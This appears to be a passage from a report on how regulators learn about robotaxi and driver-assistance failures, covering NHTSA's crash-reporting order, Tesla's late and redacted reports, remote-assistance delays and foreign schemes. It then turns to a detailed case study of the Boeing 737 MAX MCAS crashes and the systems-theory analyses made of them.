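Under the order, an event counts as a crash only if it involves a physical impact. The Waymo car that passed the school bus in Austin hit nothing, so the order did not require the company to report it. The order also did not require a report when a car stopped during the San Francisco power cut without an impact, no matter how long it blocked the street.

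Speeding is invisible to regulators in the same way. In September 2026, someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for exceeding the speed limit in active school zones, and attached three links to videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents, one from a complaint to the agency and three from social media. The cars' logs presumably record their speed at every moment, but NHTSA heard about the problem from a member of the public.

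Other crashes meet the definition, but the company never learns of them. Robotaxi fleets are well equipped to detect a collision, but Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and many cannot send crash data to the manufacturer. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the manufacturer of such a car may not hear of a crash unless the owner makes contact, and that the owner may not mention that the system was on. A manufacturer that never received notice has broken no rule. Manufacturers also have no duty to seek more detail than they receive. The order therefore puts a lighter burden on a company that collects less data.

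Even good telemetry can miss serious crashes. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward J. Markey and Richard Blumenthal quote Tesla's acknowledgement that poor mobile coverage or damage to a car's communication equipment may keep the company from capturing some events (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). They also cite Koopman's claim that Tesla received no automatic data from several fatal crashes because the impact had disabled the equipment.

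Duplicate reports inflate any crash total made by counting rows in NHTSA's public file. One crash can produce several reports if a company updates its report or if two companies know different things about the crash. NHTSA assigns matching reports a shared incident number, but the matching can fail if the vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong. Companies have also filed level 2 crashes as crashes of automated driving systems, and vice versa.

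### A misleading comparison of two firms

Undetected crashes can make a firm with more crashes look safer than one with fewer. In an invented example, firms A and B each drive 10 million miles. A has 50 crashes and reports all of them. B has 100 but reports only 40, because its cars don't detect the other 60.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual crashes | 50 | 100 |
| Reported crashes | 50 | 40 |
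| Rate the regulator sees, per million miles | 5 | 4 |
| True rate, per million miles | 5 | 10 |

The regulator concludes that B is slightly safer, when it is twice as dangerous. In general,

reported rate = true rate × share of crashes detected.

B crashes twice as often as A, so it will look safer whenever it detects fewer than half of its crashes. If B then installs better equipment and detects 90 crashes out of 100, its reported rate will rise from 4 to 9. It will appear to have become more than twice as dangerous in a year, even though its driving did not change. B's managers therefore have a reason not to buy the equipment.

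The missing reports also hide how different the two firms are. Crash counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the count. The difference between counts of 50 and 40 therefore has a standard deviation of about √90, or 9.5, so the regulator cannot tell from a gap of ten whether the firms differ. With complete reports, the gap would be 50 and its standard deviation about 12, leaving little doubt that they do.

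Underreporting is more misleading when severe crashes are more likely to go undetected. Suppose ten of B's 100 crashes are severe, and eight of these destroy the equipment that would have reported them. The regulator sees two severe crashes among the 40 reported, or 5 per cent, when the true share is 10 per cent.

A regulator can estimate what is missing if it has a second list. Suppose the police have records of 50 of B's crashes, and 20 of these are among the 40 that B reported. B has then reported 40 per cent of the crashes known to the police. If it reported the same share of all its crashes, the total is

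40 × 50 / 20 = 100.

The capture-recapture method, which ecologists use to count fish, assumes that a crash on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. That is doubtful here, because a violent crash attracts the police and may also stop the car from sending data. NHTSA checks police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies should have reported, but police reports are a weak check on level 2 crashes because the officer may not know whether the system was on.

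NHTSA has less information than the regulator in the example, because the order does not require companies to report mileage. It would receive reports of 50 and 40 crashes but could not calculate either crash rate without requesting more data. The agency defends this by saying it designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it can request mileage during an investigation.

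That is a reasonable account of the order's purpose, but companies make safety comparisons anyway. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Tesla's finance chief said that a car using the company's Full Self-Driving system was "10x safer" than one driven by a person. Tesla had compared its own airbag-deployment crashes with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, which include many milder crashes. It had also compared its fairly new cars with the average American car, which is older and has fewer safety features. It counted a crash only if the system had been on within five seconds of it, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. Nobody can check Tesla's claim against the order's data without mileage figures.

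The cost of reporting mileage as well as crashes seems small, at least for automated driving systems. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report crashes of these systems and allows two hours of staff time per report. If each monthly mileage report also took two hours, the companies would spend 67 × 12 × 2 = 1,608 extra hours a year, about 8 per cent more than the whole scheme takes now. At NHTSA's average labour cost of $126 an hour, that is roughly $200,000 across the industry. The objection to requiring mileage is stronger for level 2 systems, because a manufacturer whose cars send no data cannot know how far they drove with the system on.

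### The inquiry into Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA began to examine why Tesla had reported some crashes "several months or more" after they happened (Claims Journal, 2025). Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 25 September, lists 123 reports with potentially worrying delays. Many of their numbers run consecutively, such as 7393 to 7399 and 10093 to 10098, which suggests that Tesla filed them in batches. This fits Tesla's explanation, since a repaired data system might release a backlog all at once, but it would also fit a company that searched its records only occasionally. For some of the reports, Tesla had given the source of its information as "Internal Data Process Review", and NHTSA asked what Tesla's employees had done to find those crashes.

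In the letter, NHTSA asked about several possible causes, requesting a history of outages in Tesla's databases and telemetry and details of any faulty communication modules in the cars. It left crash damage out of the request about modules, so Tesla's answer will not show how often a severe impact keeps a car from reporting.

NHTSA also wrote that it had received allegations of crashes that customers reported to Tesla but that Tesla might not have reported to the agency. A faulty module could not explain those missing reports, because someone at the company would have known about the crashes. The information might still have been lost rather than withheld, for example if the staff who handle warranty claims never spoke to the staff who file crash reports.

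The two explanations call for different fixes. If Tesla's systems failed, the monthly report that NHTSA abolished would not have caught the fault by itself, because Tesla was reporting other crashes throughout. A better check would be for each company to report how many of its cars are in regular contact with it, so that regulators would notice a sudden drop before crashes went unreported.

Tesla sent its first answers on 21 November 2025 and asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret permanently. The public may therefore not learn the cause of the delays, even if NHTSA establishes it.

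Regulators can also wait months for answers to follow-up questions. In a separate investigation, NHTSA sent Tesla questions on 3 December 2025 and asked for answers by 19 January 2026. It later extended the deadline for one question to 13 April, more than four months after the original letter (NHTSA, 2026).

### Redactions and trade secrets

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields of a crash report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA reads all three but redacts the confidential text in the public file. It also removes the day of the crash and part of the vehicle's identification number to protect people's privacy. State governments get only the public version from NHTSA, so a state that licenses driverless cars may have to ask the company for the narrative.

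The narrative is the most useful of the three fields. Without it, a reader learns that a car hit a cyclist but not who was turning or whether the car braked. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, citing Koopman, says Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts such details. Hill and Parkinson found three more fatal crashes in the federal records that November and questioned how much the public could learn from redacted entries (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026).

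Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) accompanied the company's answers about the late reports. The answers describe which data Tesla's cars record and transmit, and how the company finds and investigates incidents. Tesla argues that competitors could use this information to improve their own software and procedures without paying for the work, and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear its brand. It adds that NHTSA has long treated such information as confidential.

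The first part of this argument is fairly strong for engineering documents. A detailed description of a telemetry system is commercially valuable, and a company that expects NHTSA to publish everything may write down less. That part is much weaker for a paragraph about a collision at a junction, because other companies publish such paragraphs and it's hard to see what a rival could copy from the fact that a car failed to brake. Harm to a brand is also a poor reason for secrecy if it comes from accurate information about crashes.

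American law gives NHTSA some discretion over what it treats as confidential. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped an older requirement that a company show substantial competitive harm. Under the ruling, commercial information is confidential if its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. NHTSA relied on this in the order, stating that it gave companies no such assurance except for the three fields. It could presumably do the same for most of the narrative in the permanent regulation, while letting companies remove any sentence that actually describes their technology.

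Markey and Blumenthal ask why NHTSA lets Tesla redact so much when the agency's chief counsel can reject a confidentiality claim. The non-profit Consumer Reports (2026) was among the commenters who raised concerns about the publication or accuracy of the data. NHTSA replied that it must follow federal law and would keep reviewing whether it could release more.

### Seven companies and fourteen questions

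The federal regulator still holds redacted information, but the order does not require any regular figures on remote assistance. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Markey's inquiry. On 3 February 2026 he sent 14 questions to each of seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often remote staff step in, where they work, what qualifications they have, how long signals take to reach them and how the companies protect the connection from hackers.

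Through the letters, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey learned that half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas and that none of the other six companies uses overseas staff. All seven refused to say how often their assistants step in.

The companies also have a case for withholding how often their cars request human assistance. Competitors might infer from the rate how mature the software is, and in San Francisco Waymo cited trade secrets when it refused to say how many cars had stalled. The rate is also easy to misread. Waymo's cars sometimes request confirmation when they could confidently proceed, so a cautious company may have more requests than a reckless one.

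Both points are better arguments against publishing a league table than against telling a regulator. Before the San Francisco power cut, a regulator that knew the rate of requests and the number of assistants could have seen how easily the assistants would be overwhelmed. The regulator could also receive the figures in confidence, or ask for the share of requests that each company considers essential. Markey does not treat a high rate as proof of danger. In his letter asking NHTSA to investigate, he accepts that remote assistants may be "an important redundancy mechanism" (Markey, 2026).

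An individual senator's letter is only a request, but NHTSA has the legal authority to order any person to file reports or answer specific questions, so it could obtain the figures.

### A limit on delay that nobody can set

The missing data have made it harder to decide whether to limit the delay between a vehicle and its remote staff. Markey's office calls for clear safety benchmarks but does not propose a maximum delay, and its report shows why choosing one would be difficult.

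The office asked for average and worst-case delays. Waymo's average was 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to its overseas ones. Nuro's average was 200 milliseconds. Motional's was 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the assistant and 80 milliseconds in the other direction. The report gives worst cases for two companies, 333 milliseconds for Zoox and 500 milliseconds for May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla supplied neither figure.

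One study found that a delay of 300 milliseconds each way could make remote driving dangerous. If NHTSA made that the limit, every company whose average delay appears in the report would meet it on average, but both companies with published worst-case figures would exceed it in their worst cases. NHTSA could not tell how the other companies' worst cases would compare, or whether a worst case happens once an hour or once a year.

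The study is also about remote driving, which matters most for Tesla, one of the two companies that gave no figures. Its staff may drive a car remotely at up to 16 km/h. At that speed, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, enough to reach a pedestrian standing close to the bumper.

Before limiting connection delay for staff who only answer questions, a regulator would need to know whether slow connections produce more wrong answers. That requires the number of requests, the delay for each and the number of errors. A limit set without this data could do harm. Several companies' cars seek a minimal risk condition when the connection is too slow, so a strict limit might leave more of them stopped in traffic.

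Crash reports help regulators only a little, because NHTSA can learn from them only after a crash. In July 2026, for example, Tesla reported a Model Y crash that it classified as a remote operator collision, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

### How much regulators can see

NHTSA's job under the order is to find defects, and it can still often do that from a handful of crashes without knowing any rates.

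In March 2026, for example, NHTSA (2026) stepped up an investigation covering about 3.2 million Teslas. The suspected defect is an information-transfer failure. When conditions such as glare or fog reduce visibility, the Full Self-Driving system may not detect that its view has deteriorated and so may not warn the driver. The agency listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. It learned of seven from reports under the order or from the news media, and of two from Tesla by other means. None came from the older early-warning system. Nine crashes among about three million cars are nearly useless as a statistic, but they were enough to justify a closer look.

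Cruise recalled its whole fleet after the dragging, and Waymo recalled its cars for passing school buses, although the order had not required reports of those violations. NHTSA also noticed the interference with fire engines and ambulances, although companies had no duty to report it. Its head spoke of a "clear pattern" in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). However, these problems were caught on bus cameras or seen by people such as fire crews, whereas nobody is there to see a robotaxi that regularly brakes too late on an empty street at night.

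Some companies also publish more than they have to. Waymo releases its driverless mileage, and its researchers compared its crash rates over 56.7 million miles with human crash rates in a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The crash counts came from Waymo's reports under the order, so outsiders can check part of the work. The paper is good evidence about Waymo, although the company's own researchers produced it. It does not help anyone judge a company that keeps its mileage secret, and a company with poor results would have less reason to publish them.

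NHTSA can also ask questions before anything goes wrong. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). But because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, the cars were already carrying passengers when NHTSA asked for the technical data.

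### Other ways to collect the information

Markey and Blumenthal want NHTSA to expand the order to require companies to report mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, as well as traffic violations, unplanned stops and interference with emergency vehicles. This would cover most of what the order missed in Austin and San Francisco, but NHTSA would need staff to read many more reports. A monthly count of minor events, with full reports only for serious ones, would be easier to manage.

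Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the federal government is planning requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The Office of Management and Budget lists a related project in which NHTSA would develop repeatable driving tests and choose metrics to "predict and to track safety outcomes". Tracking outcomes would probably require the mileage data that NHTSA declined to collect in May. Other schemes already collect different information or send it to different people.

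| Scheme | What companies or staff report | Who receives it | What remains unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Police notices of traffic violations; under the revised state rules, also stalled vehicles, system failures, hard braking and mileage | Department of Motor Vehicles | Level 2 cars; violations that no officer sees |
| Texas | A statement that driverless vehicles meet the state's conditions, and a plan for emergency crews | Department of Motor Vehicles | Mileage and near-misses |
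| Britain | Safety information that the government requires of authorised companies | Transport ministry and its inspectors | Driver-assistance systems |
| European Union and United Nations | Serious incidents, and how the system performs in service | The authority that approved the vehicle type | Much of the detail, for the public and outside researchers |
| Aviation-style sharing | Confidential accounts of mistakes and near-misses, and pooled data | A neutral organisation | The record of any one company, for the regulator |

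California comes closest to filling the gaps in the federal order. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. This would have covered the school-bus violations if an officer had been present. The department's overhaul of its rules, first proposed in 2025, shifts the focus from how often test drivers take over to failures and stoppages. The old counts of takeovers were a poor measure because a company could lower them by telling its drivers to intervene less.

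Texas relies more on what a company promises in advance. A 2025 law requires state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, and the company must declare, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition. The state can suspend an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public, but the declaration does not show how they perform once they are on the road. To use its power well, Texas would have to get that information from the federal reports, the police or the companies.

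Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals most directly with the kind of omission that Cruise made. It makes it a crime for an authorised company to give false safety information or to withhold information the government has required, with heavier penalties if somebody then dies or is seriously injured. Senior managers can also be liable. The Act creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame, and it requires the government to monitor and report on how the vehicles perform. It has not yet been tested against a company that wants to hide information. Much depends on detailed regulations, and ministers have aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

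European and United Nations rules make reporting part of a vehicle's approval. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report critical incidents to the authority that approved them. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also require regular performance reports. The authority therefore receives reports from a company whose design it has already examined, and it can withdraw the approval. This system has much the same weakness as the American one, because the manufacturer detects the incidents and decides how to describe them. The United States does not approve vehicles this way, so NHTSA cannot simply adopt the approach.

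Aviation also has a channel for people who fear punishment. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and near-misses to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally does not use these reports to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. American airlines pool flight data through a neutral organisation, MITRE, which runs a similar partnership between NHTSA and carmakers for driver-assistance features.

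A scheme of this kind for robotaxis could take reports from remote assistants and safety drivers. An assistant could report a confusing question about a school bus before anyone answered it wrongly, without going through the company's lawyers. The scheme would also collect reports of near-misses, which NHTSA does not want to make mandatory. Anonymity would be difficult because only a few companies run robotaxis in the United States, and an account of a driverless car at a particular junction would often identify the company.

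## Flight software that pilots were not told about: Boeing 737 MAX

Information-transfer failures contributed to the loss of two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft within five months, even though aviation has had confidential reporting schemes for decades and an airliner has two trained pilots at the controls. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

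In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Unlike the operator in Tempe, the pilots were paying attention and trying to regain control. The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew flew four months after Boeing had warned airlines about the malfunction, so the second crash helps show how much the missing information mattered.

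### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their casings produced extra lift that tended to raise the nose. According to *Integrating Swiss Cheese and STAMP Model* (David, Momoh and colleagues, 2026), Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors, which would spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally use the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, or balance it so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. MCAS used it to make the column feel heavier as the nose rose. Aviation regulations had not anticipated this use, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review's report on how the aircraft had gained approval. The review's experts came from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA),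 NASA and the authorities of nine other countries or regions.

MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It monitored the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. When that angle exceeded a certain threshold, MCAS turned the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees, which took a little over nine seconds. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time.

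Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the column, but this also reset it. It could activate again five seconds after they released the switches if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack. The limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each activation, not to the total. If MCAS moved the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reversed only two, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of position after five rounds, the same as after one uncorrected activation. The FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues to resolve.

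### From the sensor to the software

Mechanics had replaced the left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft shortly before the crash, and the replacement read about 21 degrees too high. The same fault had affected the aircraft's previous flight. The crew of that flight recorded the defect incompletely, and the problem remained, according to the Indonesian accident investigators' *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (KNKT, 2019). In the Ethiopian crash, the left sensor failed soon after take-off.

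MCAS did what its designers had specified, but it received wrong sensor data, so its process model contained a false angle of attack. A working sensor on the other side of the nose could have exposed the error.

The approval process made this connection easy to miss. For a new version of an existing aircraft, it focused on what the manufacturer had changed and what those changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors fit neither category, because Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended adding a category for unchanged parts that affect changed ones, as the sensors affected MCAS.

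### From the aircraft to the crew

The false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings differed. A stall warning normally prompts a pilot to lower the nose, but MCAS was already lowering it dangerously. None of these alarms indicated that MCAS was active or that an angle-of-attack sensor had failed.

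The aircraft should have displayed an alert when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing intended the alert to be standard, but the software showed it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge, so it did not work on most MAX aircraft, including the two that crashed. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, planned to correct it in a later software update and told airlines and the FAA only after the Lion Air crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) criticises Boeing for not disclosing the error sooner.

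The alert might not have helped much in the air, since it would have been one more warning, with no mention of MCAS. It would probably have been more useful on the ground. If the previous Lion Air crew had seen and recorded it, the mechanics would have had a direct reason to check the sensor.

### From Boeing to the pilots

A draft of the flight crew manual contained information about MCAS, but this was removed during the approval process. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that, as a result, the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of MCAS. Federal rules required an FAA-approved flight manual to contain all operating procedures, but FAA guidance contradicted those rules and let Boeing put most procedures in a separate manual, which it could change without approval.

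Boeing reasoned that pilots did not need to know about MCAS because, if it malfunctioned, they would notice the stabiliser moving by itself and follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, whatever the cause. This is partly reasonable, since a pilot in an emergency should not have to diagnose software, but the pilots still had to recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser.

Pilots' experience could also mislead them. On earlier Boeing aircraft, pulling back on the column stopped a runaway stabiliser. Boeing disabled that protection while MCAS was operating, because MCAS had to work when the pilot was pulling back. Nobody had told pilots that their most natural reaction would no longer work. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) argues that disabling the protection undermined Boeing's assumption that a runaway would stop early enough for the pilots to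 keep control.

### From Boeing to the FAA

Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, where moving the stabiliser about 0.6 degrees was enough. After flight tests showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The air exerts less force on the tail at those speeds, so the stabiliser has to move further, and Boeing raised the limit on its movement to 2.5 degrees.

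The safety assessment covered revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Boeing added low-speed values in revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E, but Boeing left the assessment unchanged because it considered high speed the critical case.

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS", but Boeing's descriptions were scattered across several documents and reached disconnected groups. Some officials may have been briefed, but the reviewers could not see what the briefings contained. The certification documents would not have shown the FAA's engineers which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Each document may have been accurate by itself, but the regulator did not have the information in a usable form.

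The FAA also had few people to combine the information. It had delegated much of the approval work to a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing. The FAA office overseeing that unit had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, and was also responsible for Boeing's other airliners. The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too. The reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That is plausible, since someone who saw the reliance on one sensor alongside the 2.5-degree limit could easily have questioned it.

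In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one of them to stand trial. The House committee's report, written by its Democratic majority staff, lists a "culture of concealment" among five main factors, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

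### Four seconds to react

Boeing relied on pilots to stop a false MCAS activation, so it had to assume how quickly they would act. FAA guidance for test pilots allowed one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to respond, and manufacturers used these figures as a design assumption. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

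The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support these times. The three-second figure dated to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which malfunction is coming, unlike airline pilots, who expect none on a routine flight. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to recognize and react to an event than the guidance allowed, even when they expected it. FAA studies of private and other general aviation pilots found delays of many seconds and sometimes minutes.

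In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic, according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club. The version of MCAS that the FAA later certified could complete its full movement of 2.5 degrees in ten seconds. One session cannot establish a typical reaction time, but this one gave Boeing good reason to run more. The public learned of the session only after the crashes.

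Boeing made other assumptions. The table draws on the Joint Authorities Technical Review and *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (Rose, 2024), a presentation about both accidents.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would respond within about four seconds | A test pilot had needed more than ten |
| Unwanted stabiliser movement would be continuous, so pilots would recognise a runaway | MCAS stopped and started again |
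| Pilots would fully retrim after each activation, so several activations were no worse than one | The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too short |
| Pilots of the MAX would have experience of the older 737 | The Ethiopian first officer had gone straight to the MAX |
| Analysing the worst combination of sensor faults would cover the lesser ones | A single faulty sensor was enough |

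The last assumption explains how Boeing missed a simpler danger despite an analysis that looked thorough. Boeing had already rated the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor combined with a false reading from the other as catastrophic, so it did not repeat that analysis after adding MCAS. Nobody worked out the effect of a single false reading, which would now set off alarms and push the nose down at the same time. Boeing also did not identify MCAS as needing a human-factors evaluation, partly because a version of it was already flying on a military tanker.

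### What the STAMP analyses found

Rose analyzed both crashes using CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), the STAMP-based method for investigating accidents. Most investigations had identified Boeing's false assumptions, but Rose asked why the industry's standard methods had not caught them.

The second row of the table is the best example. Boeing had written down its assumption that pilots would recognise "continuous unintended nose down stabilizer trim inputs" as a runaway and follow the checklist, but not its further assumption that a false MCAS activation would always look like that. The movement stopped at its limit or when a pilot used the trim switches, and then paused for at least five seconds after a reset. The pilots' checklist applied to movement that "occurs continuously", so a crew could reasonably conclude that it was the wrong checklist.

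In Rose's account, engineers list an assumption when they have some doubt about it. They are unlikely to list one they have not noticed making, and the standards gave them no systematic way to find it. Rose also finds that the standards integrate human behaviour poorly, offer little help with accidents in which nothing fails, and are poorly suited to analysing circular causes, such as a pilot's correction that resets the software and lets it act again.

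Rose also questions a calculation. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation as "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than one in 10 million. To reach this figure, it multiplied the probability of the failure by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in a less usual part of its flight range at the time. A failure probability of one in 10,000 would then suffice:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000.

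Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the events are independent. But a false activation can push the aircraft out of its normal range. If it always did so, the second probability would be one instead of one in 1,000, and the result would be a thousand times higher. The earlier fault-tree example with the loose connector involved the same mistake. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had a different objection to the calculation, that the FAA had intended the one-in-1,000 figure for choosing flight tests.

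The accompanying MIT thesis, Lopes Rose's *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, applied STPA to the same systems. It concluded that the method helps analysts check assumptions about human responses, find new ones and assess behaviour that the designers intended. For MCAS, an analyst would write down the unsafe control action "MCAS moves the nose down when the angle of attack is not high" and ask what could make the software's process model wrong. One obvious answer is a single false sensor reading. The analyst would then ask why the pilots might not stop the movement, and would have to compare their checklist with what they would see and feel.

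David and colleagues model the FAA, Boeing and the pilots as a STAMP control structure and mark the missing feedback between them. Their diagram usefully summarizes who lacked information, but it adds little to the official findings and explains less than Rose does about why Boeing's assessment failed.

All these analysts already knew about the crashes, so their work cannot show that STPA would have prevented them. For a report to the FAA, *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) asked experts from the FAA, NASA and other aviation bodies to learn the method and judge it. More than two-thirds of those who answered thought that STPA would catch the MAX's problems more reliably than current practice. But they were also judging in hindsight, some had missed part of the discussion of the crashes, and Thomas co-wrote the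 STPA handbook.

The same report contains better evidence from a different aircraft system, because the prediction came before the events. In 2014, an STPA of an engine control system at Rolls-Royce found a catastrophic flaw that standard analysis and two years of flight tests had missed. Similar systems, approved without STPA, later shut down both engines of an aircraft on two occasions, in the way the analysis had predicted. This account also comes from an advocate of the method.

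### The months between the crashes

Boeing first responded to the Lion Air crash by focusing on the airline's maintenance and suggesting that the pilots were at fault, according to MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024). On 6 November 2018, eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning that false angle-of-attack data could cause repeated nose-down movement and telling pilots how to respond. The next day, the FAA issued a directive that made new instructions compulsory. Neither document named MCAS, but Boeing described it to airlines a few days later.

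In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it believed the new instructions would control the risk until a fix was ready. The public learned of the estimate only a year later, after the second crash.

The Ethiopian pilots followed part of the instructions. They switched off the electric trim motor, which stopped MCAS, but the stabiliser was already far out of position and they could not move it back by hand with the cockpit wheel. Turning the wheel takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the further it is out of trim, and the engines were still at take-off power. The pilots switched the motor back on, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft dived.

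Pilots needed to retrim with the electric switches before they turned the motor off, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the procedure might not emphasise this order enough. It also found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force on the hand wheel, so someone who practised the procedure there would not have learned how hard the wheel could be to turn.

### Were the pilots poorly trained?

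Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, described the crashes as chains of events in which both the pilots and MCAS were links, according to slides published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation. Defenders of the design also pointed out that the crew of the previous Lion Air flight had faced the same fault, switched off the trim motor and landed safely.

The airlines were also at fault. The Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, and Boeing's design alone would not have caused it, as Molloy (2019) notes in *Lion Air Flight 610*. Because the previous crew's report was incomplete, the next crew took off with a faulty sensor. In Ethiopia, the pilots could have reduced power, which would have made the trim wheel easier to turn.

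But the previous crew's success is weak evidence that the design was acceptable. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, who could watch while the other two flew. The SINTEF slides also reject the general argument that a condition cannot have caused an accident if some people overcame it. Airliners also have to be safe when their pilots are tired, new to the type or surprised.

Boeing was also partly responsible for the inadequate training. The Indonesian report found that pilots had never learned how to respond quickly to this malfunction, according to Euronews (2019), and an airline could hardly train its crews for a program that was missing from the manual. Lack of information explains less of the second crash, because airlines knew about the malfunction by then. The Ethiopian crew had some of the right instructions but had to apply them within minutes, amid several alarms, in an aircraft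 that could still dive on its own because of one bad sensor.

### What changed before the MAX flew again

Airlines and regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA let it return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and operates only if they agree. It acts only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column, according to Boeing. The company also made the disagreement alert work on every aircraft and added MCAS to its manuals. Pilots had to train in a simulator before flying the MAX, a requirement Boeing had originally tried to avoid.

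These changes improve the information that the software gets from the sensors, the crew gets from the aircraft and pilots get from Boeing, but not the information that Boeing gives the FAA. The software change is the most important because it does not depend on a pilot's reaction time. David and colleagues report no critical failures in millions of flight hours since the redesign, which is encouraging. Their simulation is less informative. It shows the average deviation of the stabiliser falling from 1.68 to 0.79 degrees, but almost entirely because they assumed that the new software could move it by at most 0.9 degrees instead of 2.5. The simulation also includes neither an aircraft nor a pilot.

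With only two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which sensor is right, so it switches MCAS off. This is safe only if the aircraft handles acceptably without MCAS, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review had asked the FAA to examine. Before approving the aircraft's return in January 2021, European regulators tested it in flight without MCAS and found that it remained stable. They also let pilots disconnect a stick shaker that was giving a false warning, so that a crew with one bad sensor would have one less alarm to deal with.
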